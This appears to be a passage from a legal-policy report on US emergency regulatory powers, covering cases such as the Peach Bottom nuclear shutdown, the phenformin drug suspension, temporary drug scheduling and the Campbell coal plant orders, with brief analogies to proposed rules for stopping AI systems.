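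In October the NRC's staff put their review on hold because they thought the company had not explained why it had been unable to find its own problems, or how its remedies would address the causes it had listed. The company reorganised its nuclear business and submitted a new plan in two parts, in November 1987 and February 1988. Its chairman and president retired in March, and their successor revised the plan again in April. The staff accepted it in October 1988, more than a year after the first attempt, and then inspected the plant to see whether the changes had worked.

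In April 1989, the commissioners voted three to nothing to lift the order. Lochbaum gives the restart dates as 22 May for Unit 2 and 11 December for Unit 3, which had been shut for 986 days. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including plant modifications and replacement electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times. The NRC also proposed a fine of $1.25 million, then a record. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) noted, when it opened an investigation into who should pay for the replacement electricity, that the company had promised not to charge its customers for costs that resulted solely from the order.

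The fine was tiny compared with the cost of the shutdown. While considering the fine, the NRC's staff noted that the shutdown costs alone should have sent "a clear message" to the company and the rest of the industry. The order was meant to prevent an accident, but it also worked as a punishment, and the agency could impose it on less evidence than a punishment would ordinarily require.

The company could respond to the order and ask the NRC to change it, but it could not file a motion to set aside the order's immediate effect, which the rules have allowed only since 1992. Members of the public asked for formal hearings on the plant's wider problems. The NRC refused in 1988, partly because inspectors and an industry body had already investigated those problems. The NRC and the company held nine public meetings instead.

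The shutdown order had no expiry date. It would end when the company satisfied the NRC, but in 1987 the agency had no general criteria for deciding that. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) found the NRC's actions at Peach Bottom reasonable, including its approval of the company's plan, its inspections and its use of independent reviewers. GAO still recommended that the NRC write down its criteria for restarting a plant, which the agency did in March 1990, according to GAO's record. AI rules have a similar gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when operation could resume.

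An earlier open-ended shutdown lasted more than six years. On 2 July 1979, after the partial meltdown of Three Mile Island's Unit 2, the NRC ordered the undamaged Unit 1 to stay shut "until further order" and required a hearing before any restart, according to its *Order and Notice of Hearing*. Unit 1 did not restart until October 1985.

Ending an order only when conditions are met has an advantage for a nuclear plant, because the passage of time does not make a reactor safe. An order that expired after 30 days might have allowed Peach Bottom to reopen with the same managers and habits. The disadvantage is that the agency loses very little by delaying. The company has to prove that it is ready, while the official who issued the order never has to make a new finding to keep it in force. This is tolerable when the conditions are clear and the company can meet them, but it would be much harder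 to defend if nobody yet knew what would make the activity safe.

### Phenformin and the power to suspend a drug

The health secretary has a similar power over medicines. FDA normally offers a manufacturer a hearing before withdrawing approval of its drug. But if the secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", he or she may suspend the approval immediately and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. Congress added this power in 1962 and prohibited the secretary from delegating it.

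The power to suspend a drug's approval before a formal hearing was first used in 1977, against phenformin. The drug lowered blood sugar in people with adult-onset diabetes who did not depend on insulin, but it could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking it off the market. The Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned for an immediate suspension in April 1977. The FDA started ordinary withdrawal proceedings on 6 May and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. On 25 July, Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, suspended approval and gave the manufacturers 90 days to end general sales.

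Califano weighed five factors:

- How severe would the harm be while the ordinary withdrawal process ran its course?
- How likely was that harm?
- What would happen to current patients if the drug disappeared suddenly, given the other treatments available?
- How likely was it that the ordinary process would end in withdrawal anyway?
- Could officials protect the public in some other way?

FDA's Bureau of Drugs estimated that each year between 0.25 and 4 of every 1,000 phenformin users developed lactic acidosis, and that about half of those died. It put the total at between four and 60 deaths a month, which implies roughly 360,000 to 380,000 users. The ordinary process could take another six to twelve months, and Califano estimated in his order that between 10 and 700 people would die in that time. The upper figure is consistent with 60 deaths a month for a year, but the lower one is harder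 to explain, since four deaths a month for six months would be 24.

Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug available, but in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. The plaintiffs argued that an imminent hazard meant a crisis, and that there could hardly be a crisis when officials had held much of the data for a long time. Following pesticide cases, Corcoran held instead that it was enough to show a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the time the ordinary process would realistically take. FDA had also not known the size of the risk until it re-analysed the old data after the May hearing.

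On this approach, a hazard can be imminent partly because the regulator is slow. If withdrawing a drug took two weeks, the same death rate would be a much weaker reason to suspend it. Patients face the danger for as long as the process lasts, whoever is responsible for the delay, though the approach may seem to reward an agency for being slow.

The plaintiffs also complained that Califano had not acted immediately. The Bureau estimated that between 12 and 180 people could die during the 90-day wind-down if patients kept using the drug at the same rate. Corcoran thought the delay sensible, because most patients needed time to change treatment. Califano had also arranged a limited supply for the few whose benefit from phenformin outweighed the risk. The statute said that the Secretary "may" suspend an approval immediately, and Corcoran inferred that the Secretary could also suspend it less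 abruptly.

The ruling was preliminary. The doctors said they could eventually disprove the government's estimates, and Judge Corcoran acknowledged that the suspension would arguably be unlawful if those estimates had no foundation. He therefore refused to give the government final judgment without a trial.

Phenformin is usually cited as the only drug that a health secretary has suspended under this power. One likely reason the power is so rarely used is that the secretary must make the decision personally and then defend a technical judgment that FDA's scientists would ordinarily make. A Senate report on the 1962 law also said that the power was for an "exceptional case of an emergency" that the secretary could not correct by other means. Other means are usually available, since FDA can change a drug's label or begin the ordinary withdrawal process, and a manufacturer that expects to lose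 will often withdraw the drug voluntarily. Even in the phenformin case, in 1977, three months passed between the petition and the order, and four of the thirteen plaintiffs testified at the public hearing in between.

The third factor in Califano's test required him to consider the harm that the suspension itself might do to patients. The NRC's rule doesn't require this, although a sudden shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the licensee. After the board upheld the suspension of Safety Light's licences, it told the NRC's staff to investigate claims from the company's customers.

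### When the Constitution allows a hearing afterwards

The Fifth Amendment prohibits the federal government from taking property without due process of law, which ordinarily requires notice and a hearing beforehand. The plaintiffs in the phenformin case also raised a due process objection, which Corcoran dismissed briefly because the statute clearly allowed a suspension before any hearing and Califano had not acted arbitrarily. The Supreme Court had long accepted that protecting public health could justify acting before a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it upheld a law that let city inspectors seize and destroy rotten food without one. The owner could sue for damages afterwards if the food had been sound.

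*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) went further by allowing seizures before a hearing even though officials did not say the product was dangerous. In late 1948, federal officials brought eleven seizure actions against shipments of Nutrilite, a food supplement, because they thought a booklet sold with it misled buyers about what it could cure. The statute let them order multiple seizures if they had probable cause to believe that misleading labels would harm purchasers, and the company could contest the seizures in court afterwards. The Supreme Court held that this was enough because, where only property is at stake, due process requires a hearing at some stage but not necessarily before the government acts.

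In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court considered a law requiring the Secretary of the Interior to stop a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. The Court rejected a lower court's ruling that five days was too long to wait and that the law's criteria were too vague. It accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong, as happens in every regulatory programme, but said the constitutional question was whether the procedure as a whole was fair.

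Businesses object that a late hearing cannot repair the damage. If the regulator in the earlier headband example took 15 days to decide a challenge, Corvane would lose $3 million in sales before the first ruling and might lose some customers permanently. If Corvane won the hearing, it could resume sales but would probably not recover the money. The right to damages that reassured the Court in 1908 is often unavailable against the federal government, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims based on an official's discretionary decisions.

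The courts have not denied that such losses are real. In *Ewing*, the Supreme Court pointed out that a lawsuit or criminal charge can also ruin a business before a court decides whether the case was justified, yet the Constitution does not require a hearing before the government files one. In *Hodel*, it gave more weight to the harm the public might suffer if an order had to wait for a hearing. The NRC took the same position in 1992, when it acknowledged that people could lose their jobs while challenging an order but decided that health and safety mattered more.

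This reply is convincing when people might die, as with phenformin, but less so in *Ewing*, where the officials objected to a booklet and a few weeks' delay would mainly have cost buyers some money. Justice Jackson dissented, citing the trial court's finding that the government had brought so many actions in order to harass the company. A later hearing on whether the booklet was misleading would do little to correct such harassment.

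The Constitution limits how late the hearing can be. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing, because it had reasonable grounds to think him responsible. But the law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days afterward to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Court held that this violated due process. A short order therefore needs a particularly fast hearing. This also matters for the hearing that the FRONTIER Act would offer AI developers, because the Act's provisional orders would last at most 45 days.

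## Time limits and what repeated renewal does to them

The NRC's order at Peach Bottom had no expiry date and kept one reactor shut for 986 days. The opioid emergency that HHS declared in October 2017 lapses every 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, and it was still in force in the summer of 2026. A time limit alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a measure will last. Who can extend the measure and what that person has to show matter at least as much.

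### Four ways for a power to end

| How the measure ends | Who must act for it to continue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Congress, by passing another law | The 120-day eviction ban of March 2020 |
| On a fixed date, unless renewed | The responsible official | A public health emergency under section 319 |
| When the emergency is over | Nobody | A section 564 declaration, since 2013 |
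| When the recipient meets stated conditions | Nobody | The Peach Bottom shutdown |

A measure with a fixed end date expires unless its supporters win a vote in Congress to extend it. A measure tied to the length of the emergency stays in force until an official declares the danger over, so its opponents must persuade the official to act. The official has reason to hesitate, because ending a measure a month early can lead to deaths and end the official's career, while ending it a month late usually costs other people money. Stated conditions for ending a measure at least let the recipient work toward meeting them, although the official still decides whether they have been met.

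Renewal is a compromise in which a measure ends if the official loses interest in it, but the official can extend it if the danger persists. How well this works depends on what renewal requires, which can range from a signature to a public hearing, as under the surface-mining law in *Hodel*.

### Ninety days at a time

Under Section 319, the Secretary may renew a public health emergency based on the "same or additional facts", so nothing needs to have changed since the original finding.

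HHS renewed the COVID-19 declaration 13 times between April 2020 and the declaration's end on 11 May 2023. Most of those renewals are easy to defend. The Delta and Omicron waves both arrived after at least five renewals, and if HHS had let the declaration lapse in early 2021, it would have had to declare the emergency again within months. The last three renewals are harder to explain by the danger alone, because they came after President Biden told a television interviewer in September 2022 that the pandemic was over.

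By then, Congress had passed COVID-19 laws with provisions that lasted only as long as the emergency declarations, as Elsea and colleagues point out. One of these laws gave states extra money for Medicaid on condition that they removed almost nobody from the programme until the emergency ended. In December 2022, Congress gave that condition its own end date. The next month the White House announced that the emergency would end in May, and warned that an abrupt end would cause chaos in the health system. Joseph Califano had allowed 90 days to wind down phenformin for a similar reason. But as Congress attaches more benefits to a declaration, the decision to renew it has less to do with the original danger.

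The opioid emergency has lasted much longer. Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. renewed the declaration in March 2025 because opioids remained the leading cause of drug-related deaths, though he acknowledged that overdose deaths were starting to decline (HHS, 2025). The National Association of Counties' *HHS renews Public Health Emergency Declaration to address national opioid crisis* reported that overdose deaths had fallen 25.5% over a year but still numbered about 150 a day.

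The notice that Kennedy (2026) signed on 16 March 2026 is a single sentence. It renews the 2017 emergency determination because of the "continued consequences of the opioid crisis" and contains no figures. ASPR lists another renewal on 4 June 2026. If every renewal ran for its full 90 days, the June renewal was about the 35th and extended the emergency into September.

The emergency was real, since a disease that killed 150 people a day would qualify in any year. The renewals have also imposed little burden, because the declaration restricts almost nobody. HHS has used it to collect information and to speed up research and trial programmes for treating addiction, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid crisis emergency renewed by HHS*. No company loses sales because of it, so nobody has much reason to challenge it in court. The notices show, though, that a 90-day limit does not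 make an official explain anything if the statute accepts the same facts every time. They also do not state how far deaths would have to fall before the emergency ended.

### Temporary bans on new drugs

The Controlled Substances Act contains a time limit that officials cannot keep renewing. The Act sorts drugs into five schedules, with schedule I carrying the strictest controls and heavy criminal penalties. To add a drug to a schedule, the Attorney General must ordinarily obtain a scientific and medical evaluation from HHS, consider eight factors and offer a formal hearing. In the early 1980s, this typically took six to twelve months after police identified a dangerous new drug. Underground chemists used the delay to sell compounds that worked like a banned drug but had a slightly different structure.

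In 1984 Congress added a faster route, now in section 811(h) of title 21 of the U.S. Code. The Attorney General may put a substance in schedule I temporarily after finding this "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which exercises the power in practice, has to consider only three of the eight factors: the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. The DEA must publish its grounds and notify HHS at least 30 days before the order, and must consider any HHS comments, but it issues the order without a hearing.

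The notice period can still matter. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that many people used for pain or to stop taking opioids. Users and members of Congress protested, and in October the agency withdrew the notice and asked for public comments. This would not have happened if the ban had taken effect immediately. But if a drug is killing people every week, 30 days is a long delay.

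A temporary ban lasts two years. The DEA may extend it once, by up to one year, but only while proceedings to schedule the drug permanently are pending. To extend the ban, the agency must therefore have already started the slower process that the emergency order bypassed. Until 2012, a temporary ban lasted one year and could be extended by up to six months.

The statute also provides that a temporary scheduling order "is not subject to judicial review". Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were convicted of making a stimulant known as Euphoria after the DEA had temporarily banned it. They argued that Congress had given the Attorney General too much of its own power to define crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Touby v. United States* (1991), holding that the "imminent hazard" test, the factors and the notice requirement together put real limits on the Attorney General. The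 Court read the ban on judicial review narrowly, as barring only suits to block a temporary order in advance. A defendant could still challenge the order as a defence to prosecution, and anyone aggrieved could seek review of a permanent order. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote separately to stress how much the ruling depended on a defendant's ability to challenge a temporary order.

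This is a poor form of review for a legitimate business or laboratory, which would have to violate the order and risk prison to find out whether it was valid. A law-abiding chemist will stop work instead. The time limit therefore matters more here than in a statute that lets the recipient sue on the first day.

**Fentanyl-related substances.** Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid that chemists can modify in many ways. By 2017 the DEA was temporarily banning one variant after another. On 6 February 2018 it instead banned a whole class defined by chemical structure, including variants that nobody had yet made. The order was due to lapse on 6 February 2020, the day President Trump signed a law that extended it for 15 months and required GAO to study the effects of controlling the whole class.

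Congress then extended the ban repeatedly, usually in spending bills and in early 2022 for only weeks at a time. The HALT Fentanyl Act passed the Senate by 84 votes to 16 and the House by 321 to 104, and it put the class in schedule I permanently in July 2025. By then the temporary ban had lasted almost seven and a half years, although the DEA could have kept it in place for at most three on its own.

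Supporters of the permanent ban argued that traffickers would start inventing variants again if the order lapsed. Opponents objected that the ban attached mandatory minimum sentences to compounds nobody had tested, some of which might be harmless or medically useful. In 2021 the Biden administration had proposed combining a permanent ban with a quicker way to release substances that turned out to be harmless. Scientists could have used the years of temporary control to test more of the class, but schedule I makes research slower and more expensive, so the order made it harder to collect the evidence that might have narrowed it.

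The ban lasted despite the time limit, but because the DEA could not renew it every 90 days, Congress had to vote on extending it. Legislators who objected could force a debate about sentencing. Most of the extensions got little scrutiny, however, because voting against them meant voting against the budget.

### Seven orders for one power plant

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935, lets the Secretary of Energy order a power plant to run during a war or an emergency arising from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or a similar cause. An order that may conflict with environmental rules can last at most 90 days, but the Department of Energy can renew it for as long as it considers necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2025), the 90-day limit dates from 2015, when Congress clarified how such orders interact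 with environmental law.

Between 2000 and the spring of 2025, the department used section 202(c) for 16 events, 11 of them caused by weather. Its shortest order let power plants in Texas exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days during a heat wave. Under the department's 1981 regulations, a utility must solve its long-term supply problems itself.

The J.H. Campbell plant, a 1,420-megawatt coal plant in Michigan, was due to close on 31 May 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned the closure since 2021, and the state's regulators and the regional grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), had approved the plan. Eight days before the closure date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay open.

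*One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) compares the reasons given in the first three orders. In May 2025, the Department of Energy cited a shortage of electricity in the region and the risk of a shortfall that summer. In August, it said that high demand would continue into other seasons, partly because of new data centres for AI, and that the emergency conditions were "likely to continue in subsequent years". It gave much the same reasons for the third order in November. The seventh order runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027, and the department's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) states that the conditions behind the original order "persist". The department has also issued successive orders for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, which burns oil and gas. In December 2025, it ordered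 coal units at four more plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado to stay open.

The first Campbell order had a net cost of $53 million, or almost $590,000 a day. By November 2026, Consumers Energy said it had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The company joined the litigation to protect its right to recover the money from customers in the 11 states and one Canadian province across which federal regulators have spread the cost (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2026). It did not sue to end the orders. The usual check on a restrictive order is that a recipient who is losing money goes to court. That check was missing here, and Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organisations sued instead.

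The government defended the orders by arguing that demand in the Midwest is growing while plants that can run at any time are giving way to wind and solar power, which depend on the weather. It also argued that it should not have to wait for blackouts, because by then it would be too late to use Campbell. A retired plant loses its staff and fuel contracts, and nobody can restart it during a cold snap. Wright credits the plants that stayed open with preventing blackouts and probably saving lives.

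Environmental groups reply that Campbell has never been needed to avoid a grid emergency (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). The absence of blackouts cannot settle this, since both sides would expect it. A better test would be whether the grid still had more than 1,420 megawatts to spare, beyond its required reserves, in the hours since May 2025 when the region's supply was tightest. If it did, it could have managed without the plant.

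A 90-day order is likely to expire before a court can rule on it. The first Campbell order expired in August 2025, but the court did not hear arguments about it until May 2026. As Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* explains, both sides asked the court to decide anyway, under an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly for review. The petition covered only that first order. By August 2026, Michigan's attorney general had asked the department five times to reconsider its orders for the same plant and had petitioned the court four times.

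On 11 September 2026, almost 16 months after the first order, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against the department. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) holds that section 202(c) applies only when a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply calls for immediate action, and only if the department itself must take that action. States have the main responsibility for planning which plants to build and close, and the neighbouring provisions of the Act help them and their utilities do so. The judges therefore treated the emergency power as close to a last resort. They thought the department's reading of "emergency" invited "frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

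On this interpretation, the department's reasons for renewal count against it. States and utilities have time to plan for a shortage that will probably continue for years, and each extra 90 days gives them more. According to Utility Dive, Michigan's lawyer had warned the judges that if they rejected this interpretation, the Secretary could override any state's planning with "no limiting principle".

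The department asked the full court to rehear the case. States led by West Virginia supported the request and argued that the ruling had weakened the department "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. Wright issued the seventh order on 13 November, while the request was pending. *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland, 2026) reported on 8 December that the court had denied it. The department could still seek Supreme Court review.

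If the seventh order runs its full term, the Campbell orders will have lasted about 630 days. That would match the longest earlier use of the power that the Congressional Research Service found, from June 2017 to March 2019, when the department repeatedly renewed permission for two coal units in Virginia to run despite limits on mercury emissions. But in Virginia, the department was responding to a request, the units ran only as needed for reliability, and the need would end when workers finished a new transmission facility. Nobody has named a comparable event that would make Campbell unnecessary. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes the recent orders as a sharp break with earlier administrations, which had treated section 202(c) as a power for wars and sudden emergencies.

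### Whether expiry dates lead to real review

Studies of sunset laws have produced mixed results. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey of the American states found that 36 of them had adopted general sunset laws between 1976 and 1981, and that about a third had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time. They seldom ended an agency of any size, but they did lead to smaller changes in how agencies worked.

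The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, shows that the same kind of deadline can have very different effects at different times. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were set to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept an expiry date for section 215, which let the government obtain business records, and extended it several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the provision next came up for renewal, in June 2015, it lapsed for a day before Congress restored it without the power to collect phone records in bulk.

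The expiry date gave opponents of the programme leverage, because the government needed their votes to keep section 215. But during earlier renewals, most of them had not known what to object to. Deadlines are much less useful if the people reviewing a power cannot find out how officials have used it.

An official who renews their own order has the opposite problem. They know how the order has worked, but have little reason to look for evidence that it was a mistake. There seems to be no systematic study of how often American officials let emergency orders lapse, narrow them at renewal, or change their reasons. The best available evidence is therefore the record of individual statutes, but it is a biased sample because an order that lapses quietly after 90 days attracts no lawsuits and few articles.

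### The old record and a new finding

Renewal can become routine. The opioid notice of March 2026, for example, could be reused for the next renewal with only new dates and a new signature. But a long series of renewals is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, since some dangers last. COVID-19 was still killing large numbers of Americans after two years of renewals. Even storm declarations are often worth extending. In summer 2026, HHS renewed declarations for a typhoon in the Pacific and floods in Hawaii because repairing damaged clinics takes time after the weather has passed.

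One sign that renewal has become routine is that officials keep giving the same reasons even when circumstances change. An official who renews on the old record only has to believe that the first finding was correct. If the statute requires a new finding, the official must explain why the danger still exists, using what people have learned since the first one.

Suppose the health regulator renews its 30-day order against Corvane, the headband maker, and the next day engineers prove that another firm's charger caused the seizures. If officials have an even chance of catching the mistake at each later review, the order will last two more reviews on average, or about 60 days. If they mostly copy the old finding and have only a one-in-ten chance of catching it, the order will last ten reviews on average, or about 300 days. A 90-day order, the length the FRONTIER Act would set for final orders,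 would last about 180 days with an even chance at each review, so Corvane would be freed sooner by careful reviews every 90 days than by careless ones every 30.

A requirement for new facts is not enough if officials can choose which facts to use. A few hours before the department renewed the Campbell order in November 2025, the body that sets reliability standards for the grid published a winter assessment showing sufficient generation for the region. The Michigan Department of Attorney General (2025) accused the department of relying on outdated information. A year later the department did cite a new winter assessment, and again decided to renew. It may have been right either or both times, but neither renewal shows that it had seriously considered stopping. A new finding is a much stronger check if the official has to answer the best evidence against renewal, and if a court can read that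 answer while the order is still in force.

Officials also learn less about whether a product is dangerous when an order works. If Corvane has stopped selling headbands, a fall in seizures might mean that the headbands were dangerous or that the earlier reports were a coincidence. Officials need another source of evidence, such as a laboratory study. If months pass and no one starts one, they will have much the same evidence at each renewal.

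The persistence of a danger is also a better reason to keep controlling it than to keep using emergency procedure. In the phenformin case, Judge Corcoran determined whether a hazard was imminent by considering the harm it would do during an ordinary proceeding. On that logic, an official who has had time to finish an ordinary proceeding but has not begun one can no longer use the time it would take to justify emergency action. Temporary drug scheduling applies this idea, since the DEA gets its third year only if it has started the permanent process. Section 319 and section 202(c) have no such condition.

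Making renewal conditional on starting a permanent process is useful only if such a process exists and can handle the problem. The DEA could evaluate one new stimulant in three years, but it had banned a class of fentanyl variants so broad that most of them did not yet exist, and Congress had to settle the matter. If no agency has ordinary authority to regulate a technology, an official would have no permanent process to start, so refusing renewal would end the restriction whether or not the danger had passed.

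## Telling Congress, and what Congress can do

The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Campbell plant came almost 16 months after the first order. Congress can respond to an emergency measure much sooner, but only if its members know that an official has used the power. Many emergency statutes therefore require the official to notify Congress, though fewer make the measure depend on a vote.

### Notice, reports and approval

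| Duty | When Congress hears | Can the official act without a vote? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | Soon after the official acts | Yes | A public health emergency, within 48 hours |
| Periodic reports | At set intervals | Yes | The NRC chairman's weekly reports during an emergency |
| Advance notice | Before the official acts | Yes, after a waiting period | Major arms sales to other countries |
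| Approval | Before the measure starts or continues | No | Powers that only a declaration by Congress makes available |

The Secretary of Health and Human Services must send Congress written notice within 48 hours of declaring a public health emergency under section 319, and again after each renewal. Congress added this duty in 2002, together with the 90-day limit, according to the notes to the statute on CustomsMobile. The U.S. Code requires only "written notification of the determination". The Secretary doesn't have to give reasons, and Congress doesn't have to respond.

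Section 319 requires the Secretary to explain spending and hiring to Congress more fully than the emergency declaration itself. The Secretary must report each year to four committees on any spending from the Public Health Emergency Fund, including who received the money and for what. If the Secretary uses more than half of the special allowance for relieving staff shortages, which means hiring at least 51 people, two committees must receive an account of every appointment within 15 days.

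Advance notice gives legislators time to object, but it can delay urgent action, so laws that require it often make an exception for emergencies. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission funding bill in the 96th Congress (1979 to 1981) required the President to give 30 days' notice before moving spent nuclear fuel to an American territory. In an emergency, the President only had to notify the leaders of both chambers as soon as possible, according to the summary in Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 951*.

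The duty to get Congress's approval is the only one of these duties that lets Congress stop a measure by doing nothing. The Brennan Center for Justice listed 136 national emergency powers in 2019, and only 13 of them required Congress itself to declare the emergency.

### The NRC chairman's emergency authority

The NRC normally has five commissioners, who decide policy, rules and orders together. A committee is badly suited to running an accident response. After the Three Mile Island accident, a commission of inquiry made recommendations, and President Carter responded with a plan that clarified the chairman's role as the agency's chief executive, according to the White House fact sheet *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980).

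Section 3 of the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* gives the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) all the commission's functions in an emergency concerning "a particular facility or materials" that the NRC licenses or regulates. Without a commission vote, the chairman can declare the emergency, issue orders, decide specific policies and advise the public, or delegate these powers to another commissioner or to staff.

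In return, the chairman must follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the other commissioners informed as far as conditions allow, and give them a complete report after the emergency ends. The plan sets no time limit, does not explain how the chairman should declare an emergency, and does not require notice to Congress.

### The dispute after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The NRC's operations centre monitored the situation from 9:46 that morning until 16 May. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, led the agency's response.

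The NRC's congressional affairs staff told James Inhofe, the senior Republican on the Senate committee that oversees the agency, that Jaczko had invoked emergency powers as soon as monitoring began. In a letter of 6 April, which the NRC has published, Inhofe complained that his staff had first learned of this on 28 March, 17 days into the response. When his staff asked the other four commissioners' offices, all four said Jaczko had not told them he intended to use the powers. Inhofe also doubted that section 3 applied, since the damaged reactors were in Japan and the tsunami had stopped threatening American plants on the first day.

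In his reply for the NRC on 11 April, Jaczko defended "my exercise of emergency powers", saying the operations centre needed a single person in charge. But he argued that much of the work, such as monitoring events and speaking for the agency, fell within his ordinary authority. He wrote that he had briefed his colleagues often and that the agency had told the public in press releases that it was responding. When Representative Darrell Issa later asked what authority the agency had over accidents at foreign reactors, the NRC (2011) began its written answer with section 3.

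The argument was partly partisan. Representative Edward Markey, a Democrat for whom Jaczko had once worked, published a report defending him. Markey's office (2011) cited NRC guidance that gave the chairman "sole discretion" over when to declare an emergency, and said Jaczko had kept the other commissioners fully informed.

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside the agency, mostly cleared Jaczko on this point. The inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2012 found that he had not exceeded his authority, because section 2 of the plan already let him direct the response as chief executive. It also found that he had made no unilateral policy decisions affecting American licensees and had made reasonable efforts to keep his colleagues informed. He never formally declared an emergency under section 3, and no rule required him to.

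The investigators were more critical of the uncertainty this created. Jaczko had not given a clear answer when they, a commissioner and members of Congress asked whether he was using section 3. Without a declaration, the other commissioners could not be sure he owed them a report, and were less able to hold him to account if he did not provide one. The investigators also found that his testimony to two congressional committees in December 2011 conflicted in five areas with what senior NRC officials had told them. A duty to notify Congress has the same weakness, because the official who used the power also writes the notice.

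### What Congress changed

In December 2011, Representative Lee Terry and two colleagues introduced the *Nuclear Emergency Re-establishment of Obligations (NERO) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2011). The bill would have required the chairman to declare an emergency, based on an imminent threat to a facility or materials the NRC regulates, before using emergency authority. The chairman would have had one hour to tell the other commissioners and four days to tell Congress, and would have had to end the emergency once the threat was over.

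Congress adopted a narrower remedy, a clause in the laws that fund the agency. Terry told the House that an earlier version had passed in the previous Congress, and complained about having to renew it every year. Allison Macfarlane, who succeeded Jaczko as chairman, opposed the clause as "too burdensome". Congress made it permanent in December 2014.

The clause is now in the U.S. Code under *Notification and reports by Chairman*. Within a day of starting to use the authority in section 3, the chairman must notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees, and explain the circumstances. The chairman must then report to the committees at least weekly, notify them within a day of giving up the authority, and send them the final report a day after the commissioners receive it.

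Macfarlane's objection has some merit, because the first day of a reactor accident is a bad time to write to committees. But staff can draft a short explanation, and the chairman already had to keep the commissioners informed. Weekly reports also have an advantage over a single notice, because the chairman must account for new actions as the emergency continues.

A bigger problem is that the duty begins only when the chairman starts acting under section 3. If the inspector general was right that Jaczko had acted under section 2, the clause would not have required him to notify Congress in 2011. The clause does give a chairman a strong reason to decide which authority he or she is using, and legislators can now ask which one it is on the first day. The NERO bill would have gone further by making a declaration a condition of using the power.

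### Reports on accidents and near misses

Congress cannot learn from notices of orders about cases in which an official should have acted and did not. Section 208 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 partly fills this gap for nuclear regulation. It requires the NRC to report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress, meaning unscheduled events that the agency considers significant for public health or safety. The NRC must report these events whether or not it issued an order, and must give each event's date, place, cause and likely consequences, along with what has been done to prevent a repetition.

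The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes nine events, none of them at a commercial nuclear power plant. Four were medical events. The others included the loss of a radiation source used for industrial imaging and two cases in which pregnant workers received too much radiation.

These reports help legislators see patterns but arrive too late for Congress to influence an emergency. Congress reduced their frequency from quarterly to annual in 1995. The latest one appeared in June 2026 and covered the year beginning in October 2024, so an event in the first weeks of that year would have reached Congress in this form about 20 months later. The NRC decides which events are significant enough to include, under criteria it writes itself.

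### Why one chamber can no longer cancel an order

For much of the twentieth century, Congress had a stronger tool, the "legislative veto". When Congress gave officials broad powers, it could reserve the right for one chamber, or both acting together, to cancel a decision without the President's signature. Either chamber could have blocked Carter's plan for the NRC this way. Members introduced resolutions to do so in both, but the House rejected its resolution in May 1980.

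The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The statute let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision. In December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others, without a debate or a recorded vote, and Chadha sued.

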